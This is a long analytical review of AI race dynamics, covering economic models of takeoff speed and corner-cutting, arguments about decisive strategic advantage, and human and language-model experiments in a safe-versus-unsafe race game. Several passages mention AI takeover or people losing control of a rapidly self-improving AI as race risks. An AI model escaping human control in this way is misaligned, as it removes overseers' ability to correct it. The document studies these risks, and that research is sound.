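How decisive a head start is strongly affects both the length of the takeoff and the risk. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating any one rival by 2.5. If each month of head start counts half as much, the takeoff lengthens to 29 months and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it counts twice as much, labs finish in less than 15 months and the risk is 81 percent.

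Gan also varied the length of the takeoff. The first column below shows the length when labs use half their compute for capability research, and the next three show the results when labs choose how much to use. The value of a head start stays the same throughout.

| Reference takeoff | Compute racing labs use for capability research | Racing labs finish in | Risk with racing | Risk with a common rule |
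|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 10% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% | 8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 6% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 5% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 4% |

Labs race harder in shorter takeoffs. Gan assumes that every takeoff carries a 75 percent risk at the reference speed, so a shorter one concentrates the same risk in fewer months. Each month with a dangerous model then adds more risk, while a month of safety research helps about as much as before, so slowing down becomes less attractive. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start would make labs settle on using exactly half their compute for research.

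These results concern fast progress, not sudden progress. In every version of the model, capability follows a smooth, predictable path, so no lab can make an unexpected breakthrough. Training adds the same risk per unit of capability whether a lab makes one large advance or many small ones, apart from the effect of what the lab learns about safety between advances. The model therefore can't show whether one large advance is harder to control than several small ones.

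In this model, labs cut corners by using too much compute for capability research, because Gan fixes the share for safety research at 5 percent. If a rule raised the safety share to 25 percent, racing labs would increase their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. If only one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would also fall only a little, to 57 percent.

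If competing labs publish all their capability findings immediately, they slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab can get ahead, so they have no lead to compete for. Each lab's research also advances all three labs together, so the lab gains only a third of the time its research saves the group, which again matches the third of the losses it bears. In practice, delays and secrecy weaken this effect. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

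### When a shared disaster deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan, reaches a much darker conclusion about hazard. Two players, such as the United States and China, decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the players share a prize V, with a fraction S going to the follower. If it isn't, each suffers a loss D. The leader and follower can expect

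Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines include the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a player compares them. Moving first is therefore better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I.

For example, suppose deployment costs the leader 10 and is safe 60 percent of the time. If it is safe, the leader wins a prize of 100 and the follower gets nothing. If each player loses 200 in a disaster, the leader expects −30 and the follower −80, so each player would rather move first even though the leader expects a loss. If each player instead loses 2,000, the leader expects −750 and the follower −800, so the advantage of moving first is 50 in both cases.

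Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. It runs from about 17 to 150 when the loss from a disaster is 200, and up to 1,350 when that loss is 2,000. A worse disaster increases the number of cases in which players act against their joint interest, without making them more careful.

For the same reason, Tan expects that a smaller accident would not slow the race just by convincing players that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought. The accident could even speed up the race if each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because moving first would then seem to protect everyone. Sharing the prize works better. In the example, neither player gains by moving first if the follower gets more than about 42 percent of the prize.

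In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard restrains firms because a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too, which ends the danger. In Tan's model, a player that waits can't prevent a disaster, because a rival deploys at the same moment with the same risk. The size of the disaster therefore affects a firm's decision to wait only if waiting makes the disaster less likely.

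A small change to Tan's example connects the two. Suppose that when one player waits, the other also holds back with probability z, so nobody deploys and both get zero. Moving first is then better only if z is below 62.5 percent when a disaster costs 200, or below 6.25 percent when it costs 2,000. Tan assumes that z is zero, so the cost of disaster has no effect. But if there is even a modest chance that the rival will also hold back, a large enough disaster cost deters both players.

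In Fudenberg and Koh's example of slow detection, if a rival never notices that a firm has stopped, stopping is worse than racing at any level of hazard, which agrees with Tan. Tan makes a similar distinction in discussing a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a severe enough risk can sustain mutual restraint. Players in the RAND study choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and treat the rival's acceleration as given.

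The cancellation also fails if waiting makes the rival's system safer. Suppose waiting gives the rival time to reduce the chance of disaster from 40 to 35 percent. Moving first is still better by 40 if the loss from a disaster is 200, but waiting is better by 50 if the loss is 2,000.

Tan's assumptions fit a race that ends with one sudden deployment, because a rival has no time to respond to restraint or improve its system. Gradual progress gives competitors more chances to do both, as long as they can see each other's advances. If they hide their newest models until the last moment, each may again have to assume that waiting will change nothing.

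## Arguments over whether sudden or gradual progress is more dangerous

Few formal models of AI races directly vary how large each advance is, so much of the debate over sudden and gradual progress has taken place in essays and policy papers. Some writers fear that a sudden jump in capability would free one company from the rivals, customers and courts that restrain it, while others fear that a long series of small advances would keep competing companies rushing for years.

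### The case against jumps

Askell and colleagues argue that a system that packed many years of ordinary progress into one step would put its developer years ahead of its nearest competitor. They give the example of a company today whose tools for cyberattack and defense are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. Such a company could undermine its competitors or seize resources, so its success would depend little on what customers thought of its products. Liability law may lag behind the technology, comes too late for a catastrophe, and would be hard to enforce against a company that powerful. Askell and colleagues conclude that safety measures taken in advance, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, may work better than penalties after the fact.

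A system may be "years ahead" because it contains ten years of progress at the old rate, yet rivals may need only ten months to copy it. The atomic bomb suggests that a jump can produce a long lead even when secrets leak. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, but still needed four more years to build its own bomb. AI may be easier to copy, because a thief can take a trained model as a file. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only the top level would stop a determined, well-funded state, and reports that AI companies generally rank at level 2 or 3. Rivals can also narrow a lead without theft by training their own models on the leader's outputs.

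Losing market discipline may matter less than it seems, because customers are bad at judging the risk of rare disasters. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that buyers can't easily assess the safety of a complex model, and that many of the people a failure would harm aren't customers. A jump would therefore mainly remove pressure to fix faults that customers can see.

Liability is limited when the harm a company causes exceeds what it can pay. A company worth 100 with a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000 can expect to pay 1 in damages rather than 10, whether it reached that level of capability in one jump or a hundred small steps. Askell and colleagues also accept that continuous progress, if it were fast enough, could leave courts and regulators unable to keep up.

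Small steps may still help by producing warning accidents, which are failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Askell and colleagues' argument about liability is stronger if a jump rules out such accidents, though they don't claim that it does. A company can pay for a small accident, and customers and regulators can respond before the next model arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing gives researchers less time to study each generation of models. A jump would skip some generations, so nobody would see how they fail.

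But a record without accidents can be misleading. If each of ten releases has a 5 percent chance of a visible accident, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of them has one. The lab might then dismiss the danger just before it releases a much more capable model. Even an accident may not slow anyone down, and in Tan's model it could speed up the race. Small steps also give little protection if they come faster than people can investigate what went wrong.

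### The case against small steps

The opposite argument, that gradual progress is more dangerous, also takes its main premise from Askell and colleagues. They expect cooperation on safety to be harder when the front-runners are close, because each gains more by breaking an agreement, and they expect a front-runner to have less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. If gradual progress keeps companies close, a small cut in safety work can decide who is ahead, and companies face that temptation with every release. A sudden jump could settle who leads and let that company be careful. The earlier example with different numbers of steps supports this argument for evenly matched rivals, who gain more from a shortcut when the steps are smaller.

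A 2018 essay, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, traces the pressure to a "cliff" in models like that of Armstrong and colleagues, where the slightest extra speed can turn certain defeat into certain victory. If luck makes the chance of winning rise smoothly with speed, the lab should shift resources away from safety only when

(percentage fall in its chance of a safe system) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < fraction of value lost if the rival wins.

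The right side compares the value the lab expects from a rival's victory with the value it expects from its own. Suppose a small shortcut lowers the chance of a safe system by 1 percent and raises the chance of winning by 2 percent. The left side is then 0.5, so the lab takes the shortcut only if a rival's victory is worth less than half as much to it as its own. As in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a lab has less reason to take the shortcut when a breakthrough depends heavily on luck.

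A reader of the essay argues in a comment that the real problem is the steady reward for slightly better AI. The commenter suggests a model with hundreds of rounds, in which labs earn money and power in proportion to what they invest in capability. A lab that produces nothing profitable along the way can't pay for a large research team. A reply in the same discussion suggests that a fast takeoff might then be safer, provided people know it is coming.

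Small shortcuts could add up to a large risk. Suppose two labs compete through 100 successive models. On each model, a lab can earn 10 percent more by skipping some tests, but this adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that ruins both labs. If a lab's future business is worth as much as the income from 50 models, the added risk costs it an average of about 5 percent of one model's income, which is less than it gains from the shortcut. If both labs take the shortcut every time, neither gains customers from the other, and the chance of a disaster over the 100 models is 18 percent.

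Askell and colleagues note that repetition also makes cooperation easier, because labs can reward restraint and punish shortcuts. If one shortcut led both labs to skip tests from then on, the lab that started it would gain a tenth of one model's income and lose about 4.5 times that income. The threat of that loss deters labs only if they can see each other's shortcuts, and a skipped test is harder to notice than a new model. After a single decisive jump, there is no later round in which to punish anyone. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid continuous progress may have the same problem.

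A leader can pull away even when progress is gradual. Askell and colleagues cite research by Breitmoser and colleagues, who found that perpetual research races tend to become monopolies. In Harris and Vickers's models, too, followers reduce their effort and the leader's advantage grows. Gradual progress is therefore most likely to prolong a close race when knowledge leaks quickly enough for followers to catch up.

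A clear lead calms a race only if the other competitors accept it. Comments on *Pause from behind losing heroically* give several reasons a laggard might keep racing. It may hope to catch up through luck, or expect even a second-rate system to be very valuable. It may also dislike the leader so much that it would rather see AI take over than let the leader win.

How dangerous a sudden jump is also depends on when the risk arises. Before the jump, every lab that might make the breakthrough has some reason to hurry, and the winner can be careful without fear of losing the race only once it has the new system. That caution helps if the main risk comes from how the winner uses the system, but it comes too late if building the system is the dangerous part.

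### Whether gradual progress can produce a decisive lead

If gradual progress can also give one competitor a decisive lead, it may combine close rivalry with a winner-take-all prize. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2019 essay that gradual progress could produce such a lead. The essay assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread across many projects, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same power. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

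This requires the lead to survive as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo expected the top labs to use public research while keeping their own discoveries secret, with enough funding to go years without a profit. Leaks would speed up less than research because labs would still be human institutions. In one scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months, which Kokotajlo equated with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If the speedup were 10 to 100 times, the equivalent would be only 5 to 50 years.

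Kokotajlo later rejected the argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough to make world domination possible.) The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart get farther apart as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of a lab's new ideas come from public research, that research is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leading lab's lead in ideas may still grow slightly, but its lead in time shrinks.

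Suppose a follower gains 10 ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. Progress then speeds up, so that both gain 90 public ideas a year and the leader gains another 10 in secret each year. After three years, the lead has doubled to 60 ideas but shrunk in time from three years to eight months, because the follower now gains ideas nine times as fast.

Faster progress can make cutting corners more useful to a follower even while the leader's advantage in ideas is growing, though Kokotajlo doesn't discuss this. A shortcut that saves the follower one month closes a thirty-sixth of the original gap but an eighth of the later one.

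Kokotajlo withdrew only part of the original case. The review still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive and that such leads are fairly common. It also suggests that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. When a reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." If power does depend on the lead in ideas, the leader in the example has become more powerful even though its lead in time is shorter.

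Even a lasting lead may be too small to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination might require AI at level 30 on some capability scale while rivals are at level 15, not level 29. They also point out that if AI improved itself very quickly, people might lose control of it, in which case no company or country would hold the advantage.

Sytsma's RAND model shows how feedback between technology and deployment could make a lead last without any jump. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has worn off, the gaps between two economies change as follows:

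yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap.

When knowledge and adoption spread to the follower, a and d are negative. The gaps then close if a × d is greater than b × c, and grow if it is less. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, a and d are both −0.2, while b and c are both 0.9. If the two gaps start equal, they double about every year, even though knowledge spreads quickly. If b and c were only 0.1, the same gaps would halve about every seven years.

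Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition with many combinations of parameter values, and also included a feedback in which the leader invests its extra income in hardware. Depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the economies tended to converge in 20 to 24 percent of runs, while the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent. In about 96 percent of these extreme cases, AI progress reinforced itself, so a larger technology gap grew faster even without any boost from deployment.

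These percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma sampled *a* uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. The values of *b* and *c* ranged from 0 to 1 because no data exist to narrow them. The report also cites Kokotajlo's 2019 essay without mentioning the later review, but the model doesn't depend on the essay.

Which of Kokotajlo's two positions is right depends on whether a leader's private feedback is stronger than the progress it shares with everyone else. Sytsma's simulations suggest that the source of the feedback also affects whether a follower can recover. Without self-reinforcing AI progress, the strongest countermeasures, applied once the leader's income was five times the follower's, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. With self-reinforcing progress,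 they prevented it in only 12 percent, which would give a follower good reason to hurry while the gap was still small.

Sytsma's model doesn't include a choice about safety, assumes that AI works reliably, and compares economies rather than companies. But if the same feedback operates between companies, a small early lead is worth much more than the income it brings at first. Under gradual progress, companies would then be most tempted to cut corners early on, before any of them had pulled away.

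### Whether AI development is a race at all

A more basic objection is that competitors may not gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue this about countries trying to build AGI. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both countries race, and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because haste increases the risk of nuclear war, AI takeover and other disasters, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser.

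Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these payoffs, however, racing is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint is clearly better than racing while the rival holds back only if cooperation brings some further benefit, which they also expect.

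The earlier example of firms building AGI shows how the danger can change the game. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 150 if there is one. The table assumes two firms that are equally likely to finish first if both build.

| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | Only this firm builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 25 | −10 | −45 |
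| 50% | 0 | −25 | −50 | −75 |

If both firms put the risk at 30 percent, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Above 40 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each firm builds only if it expects its rival to build. A warning accident that raised both firms' estimates from 30 to 50 percent could therefore make a voluntary pause possible.

A stag hunt can still turn into a race if the firms don't trust each other. In the second row, a firm should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes the other side more likely to join in, but they don't say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. They favor agreements that each side can verify. Kokotajlo and co-authors take a similar approach in their policy plan, *AI 2040*. According to Lawfare, the plan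 relies on extensive openness about AI research between the United States and China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was underway. Their reasons were that governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and many advanced models were openly available. But they define a race as having a clear finish line, such as the ability to dominate everyone else. Companies competing for customers can have reason to hurry without a finish line, as in the perpetual races that Askell and colleagues describe. The argument therefore applies more to a contest between countries for one decisive breakthrough than to companies that earn money from each small improvement.

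### Five predictions

Both sides depend on claims about behavior, such as whether close rivals take more risks and whether leaders slow down when they can. The models make five predictions that experiments and past races can test.

1. **Challengers invest more than leaders when steps are large and uncertain.** This comes from Reinganum's model of a race for a drastic innovation. Gilbert and Newbery's auction model predicts the opposite when a leader can reliably secure the next advance by outspending its rival.

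2. **Effort and corner-cutting peak when rivals are close.** Harris and Vickers's models make this prediction about effort, and the model of Armstrong and colleagues makes it about safety when rivals know each other's capabilities.

3. **Competitors that are far behind quit or gamble.** Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole predict that they will quit, while Cabral predicts that they will choose riskier research. Askell and colleagues cite a 2003 model by Doraszelski as an exception, since its laggards sometimes invest more to catch up.

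4. **Steeper prizes lower quality.** In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors give up more safety when second place is worth less compared with first.

5. **Strong spillovers weaken the incentive to race.** This comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model and from Gan's. The model of Aghion and colleagues predicts the opposite for a small amount of copying between distant rivals.

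## Laboratory experiments on races

Laboratory experiments can test some of these predictions on people who compete for real money. Experimenters set the prize, the rules and sometimes the starting positions, so they can see how people respond to a lead or a close rival more easily than they could in a real industry. Most of these experiments measure how much participants invest, but a recent one lets them trade safety for speed.

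### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

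A winner that had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 0.6, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Tied players each faced their own risk, but a loser faced none.

The table shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round. The last three columns give a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

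| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 0.9 | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

In this race, a single Unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead of a careful rival, which is enough to win the whole prize. But if both players always choose Unsafe, neither gains a lead, and at the two higher risk levels both end up much worse off than if they had been careful.

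Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, and that people's attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Unsafe choices were about 8 percentage points more common at a maximum risk of 0.1, but this is weak evidence that the maximum risk affected choices, because the researchers added that condition later and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

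Participants' choices also differed from the predictions of the researchers' model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. With little random behavior, the model predicts that nearly everyone will choose Unsafe at 0.1 and 0.6 and hardly anyone will at 0.9. Its predictions come closer to the data only when it includes a lot of random behavior.

The rival's last move predicted participants' choices better. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

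The effect of position was less consistent. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If participants who were level chose Unsafe half the time, those a step behind would do so 57 percent of the time and those a step ahead 43 percent. But after a participant's own Unsafe choice, being a step ahead was estimated to raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe again to about 55 percent. Averaged over all situations, being ahead made Unsafe choices slightly more common, if anything, so the paper's title overstates its evidence.

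Since luck played no part in progress, a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. People inclined to take risks therefore tended to get ahead, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the lead itself. A player so far behind that they are certain to lose can't suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe earns them 1.4 extra points per round without risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they describe them as associations rather than causes. When they used the type of analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs taking more risks overall than others, the estimated effect of the rival's last move fell by more than half. Both that effect and the effect of position then fell just short of statistical significance.

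### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

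Some models responded to the maximum risk much more strongly than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 0.1, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 0.9. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. But GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level.

A model with a humanlike average could still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues built a statistical predictor of each player's next choice and measured how much each fact about the race contributed to its predictions. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the total contribution for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human figure, at 51 percent, although it chose Unsafe far less often than people did. People also varied more among themselves. Pham and colleagues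 sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues gave the models descriptions of the company's executive that ranged from cautious to bold about taking risks. The share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. Human players' willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how they played.

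In races with three to five players and no such description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the bolder descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied for the lead than when last. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because players who had chosen Unsafe more often were more likely to be in front, an explanation that also applies to the human data.

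It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions about it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. These results are a poor guide to how AI systems would behave if they helped run a real company.

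### Effort when rivals are close

Other experiments offer no unsafe option, but they show how people's effort varies with the gap between competitors. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports an experiment in which 94 participants played 470 two-player races to 16 points for a prize of 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could make no effort, gain 1 point at a low cost, or gain 2 points at four times that cost. In the longer races, average effort, measured from 0 to 2, was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers.

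*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end, and also found that people invested most when rivals were close. The desire to beat a rival for its own sake explained little of this. A model in which people usually, but not always, choose the more profitable option could explain it.

In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) increased competition by lowering what two firms earned when they were tied. Tied participants then invested more, as the theory of step-by-step innovation predicts. Because the researchers set the amount of competition themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between participants who happened to be tied and those who weren't.

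Zizzo's 2002 test of the Harris and Vickers model, *Racing with Uncertainty*, gives less support. Level competitors invested more near the finish, as predicted, but participants in general invested more as they advanced, so the rise may have had little to do with being level. The relationship between investment and the gap between competitors mostly differed from the prediction, and leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind.

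On balance, these experiments support the prediction that effort peaks when rivals are close. They don't show whether corner-cutting peaks there too. The AI game could have tested this, but its main analysis assumes that corner-cutting only rises or only falls as a player's position improves from far behind to far ahead, so it can't detect a peak in the middle.

Close rivals may also find it easier to cooperate at first, though Askell and colleagues expected the opposite. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do research together. Pairs that started level were more likely to cooperate than unequal pairs, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. An early agreement between equals may therefore fail near the end of the race.

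Kassab and Xie's experiment also included spillovers, represented by a bonus point for each player whenever both made an effort. Participants worked harder after a round with a bonus, which seems to contradict the prediction that spillovers weaken the incentive to race. However, both players had already been competing in those rounds, so they may simply have kept competing. And since only players who made an effort could receive the bonus, it rewarded research in a way that ordinary leaks don't.

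### When followers give up or gamble

Kassab and Xie's game is based on a model by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole. In that model, a follower two or more steps behind quits and the leader slows down. The table shows what participants did when the gap was that large.

| Position | No effort | Low effort | High effort | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% | No effort |
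| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% | No effort |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% | No effort |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% | Low effort |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% | Low effort |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% | Low effort |

Most followers who were two points behind tried to catch up, and most leaders sprinted to stay in front. Followers who were at least five points behind made no effort 94 percent of the time. So people do give up, but at a much wider gap than the theory predicts.

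In the longer races, this extra competition cost pairs who started two points apart 20 percent of the money they could have earned together, and pairs who started four points apart 14 percent. The theory predicts no loss when one player starts at least two points ahead, because the follower should quit at once. Followers rarely gained from persisting, since players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. If companies behave similarly, a narrow lead won't reduce competition as quickly as the models suggest.

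The other experiments had mixed results on whether one competitor takes over. Zizzo's races didn't approach monopoly as the gap widened, but most of Breitmoser and colleagues' races drifted toward an entrenched leader. In Breitmoser and colleagues' theory, small changes in the conditions determine whether competition lasts or one leader takes hold, but participants reacted to those changes far less than the theory predicts. In the 2018 experiments on step-by-step innovation, fiercer competition led participants who were behind to invest less, probably because catching up would have earned them less.

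None of these investment games offered a choice between a steady technology and a risky one, so they can't show whether followers gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han cite tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the prizes were closer to winner-take-all. Their own AI game adds little to this evidence because unsafe development in it reliably sped up progress, whereas the gambles Cabral modeled make progress more erratic without raising its average speed. There is therefore better evidence that distant followers quit than that they gamble.

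### An experiment on the size of steps

Fernández Domingos and Han changed only the maximum risk, so their results don't show how the size of each step affects safety. The prize was small, and participants may treat the loss of £2 more lightly than a company would treat its own destruction. A setback also harmed only the player who caused it. If it had ruined both players, caution would no longer have protected a player from a reckless rival, and, as in Tan's model, the shared danger might not have deterred either. The participants were also individuals who played one short, anonymous race. A company has a reputation to protect and employees who may object to a shortcut, but it may also have investors who demand speed.

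A direct test could compare two groups that advance at the same average speed in races of 20 rounds. In the small-step group, choosing Safe earns 1 point per round and choosing Unsafe earns 1.5. In the large-step group, players score only through breakthroughs worth 10 points each, and the chance of one in each round is 10 percent for Safe and 15 percent for Unsafe. The table shows how a player's chance of winning changes if it always chooses Unsafe instead of Safe against a rival that always chooses Safe. A tie counts as half a win.

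| Starting position | Small steps: Safe → Unsafe | Large steps: Safe → Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% → 100% | 50% → 68% |
| 15 points behind | 0% → 0% | 21% → 40% |
| 15 points ahead | 100% → 100% | 79% → 89% |

If people respond to these odds, tied players should cut more corners when steps are small, while leaders and followers should cut more when steps are large. To test this, the researchers would need to assign starting positions at random, so that a lead no longer reflected a player's earlier risks. They should also remove the extra income for choosing Unsafe, so that a player with no chance of winning has no reason to choose it.

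These two groups differ in how much their progress depends on luck, as well as in the size of their steps. A third group could receive its 10 points predictably, each time it completed 10 points' worth of work. Its odds of winning would match those of the small-step group. If its players also took the same risks as that group, uncertainty rather than step size would explain the difference between the original two groups.

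Each group could then play one version in which a setback ruins only the player who caused it and another in which it ruins both. A further version could give the runner-up part of the prize. The experiment would need many participants, because people's Unsafe rates varied widely in the AI game. With a similar spread, about 100 people per condition would usually be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference, but a 5-point difference would require roughly 400.

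## Evidence from past races in industry and science

Drug companies, disk-drive makers and laboratory scientists have raced for years at a time, with their businesses or careers at stake rather than a small cash prize. Researchers have used records of these races to study who invested, who gave up and how good the results were. Because the researchers couldn't assign leads or rewards at random, they had to separate the effects of the race from the effects of other differences between competitors.

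### Drug companies' research spending

If a research race is a prisoner's dilemma, a company should spend more when its rivals do. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to invest?*, looked for this reaction in drug discovery, using internal records from ten major drug firms on each of their research programs. Four pharmaceutical companies helped fund the study.

Rivals' spending can rise together even if they ignore each other. A new discovery in biology, for example, may lead every firm to work on the same disease. After accounting for such common causes, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between rival firms' investments, so the firms don't seem to have matched each other's spending.

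Cockburn and Henderson also found that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well. A winner-take-all race should produce the opposite pattern, because each discovery by a rival leaves fewer for everyone else. They took this finding as a sign of large spillovers. For example, rivals may learn from one firm's success that a certain kind of treatment works, even if a patent protects the drug itself.

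The main alternative explanation is that the firms had the same opportunities. If a university laboratory discovers the cause of a disease, all ten firms may find drugs more easily without learning anything from one another.

The weak correlation in spending also has more than one possible explanation. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-step race, a follower slows down when its rival gets ahead and speeds up when it catches up, and reactions like these could cancel out on average. Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge that strategic behavior can produce many different spending patterns. They conclude only that drug companies probably don't waste as much of the prize on competition as the most extreme models predict.

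These results fit prediction 5, that strong spillovers weaken the incentive to race. But evidence from one industry can't show that spillovers caused the lack of racing. Comparing areas of drug research where knowledge spreads at different speeds would provide better evidence.

### Leaders and challengers in disk drives

Economists have studied makers of hard disk drives closely because the technology changed quickly and its progress is easy to measure. Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, after controlling for technological opportunity, limits on firms' financing and firm turnover. The pattern was weaker where rivalry should matter less, such as among firms that made drives for their own computers, which suggests that rivalry at least partly caused it.

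A later study followed areal density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk, through the industry's whole history. The leaders in one year were less likely to innovate in the next than the firms right behind them, so firms tended to leapfrog one another. Laggards also survived longer than they would in a winner-take-all race, and differences in market strategy didn't explain their survival well. Progress looked more like a random process in which a firm's gains tend to be proportional to the level it has already reached. Such a process favors leaders on average, but luck also matters a lot.

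The timing of new products could create the same pattern without any rivalry. Suppose three identical firms take turns releasing a drive, one each year, and each new drive is the best on the market. The firm with the newest drive is always the leader, and it also has the longest wait until its next release. Leaders would then seem reluctant to innovate, even if no firm paid attention to its rank.

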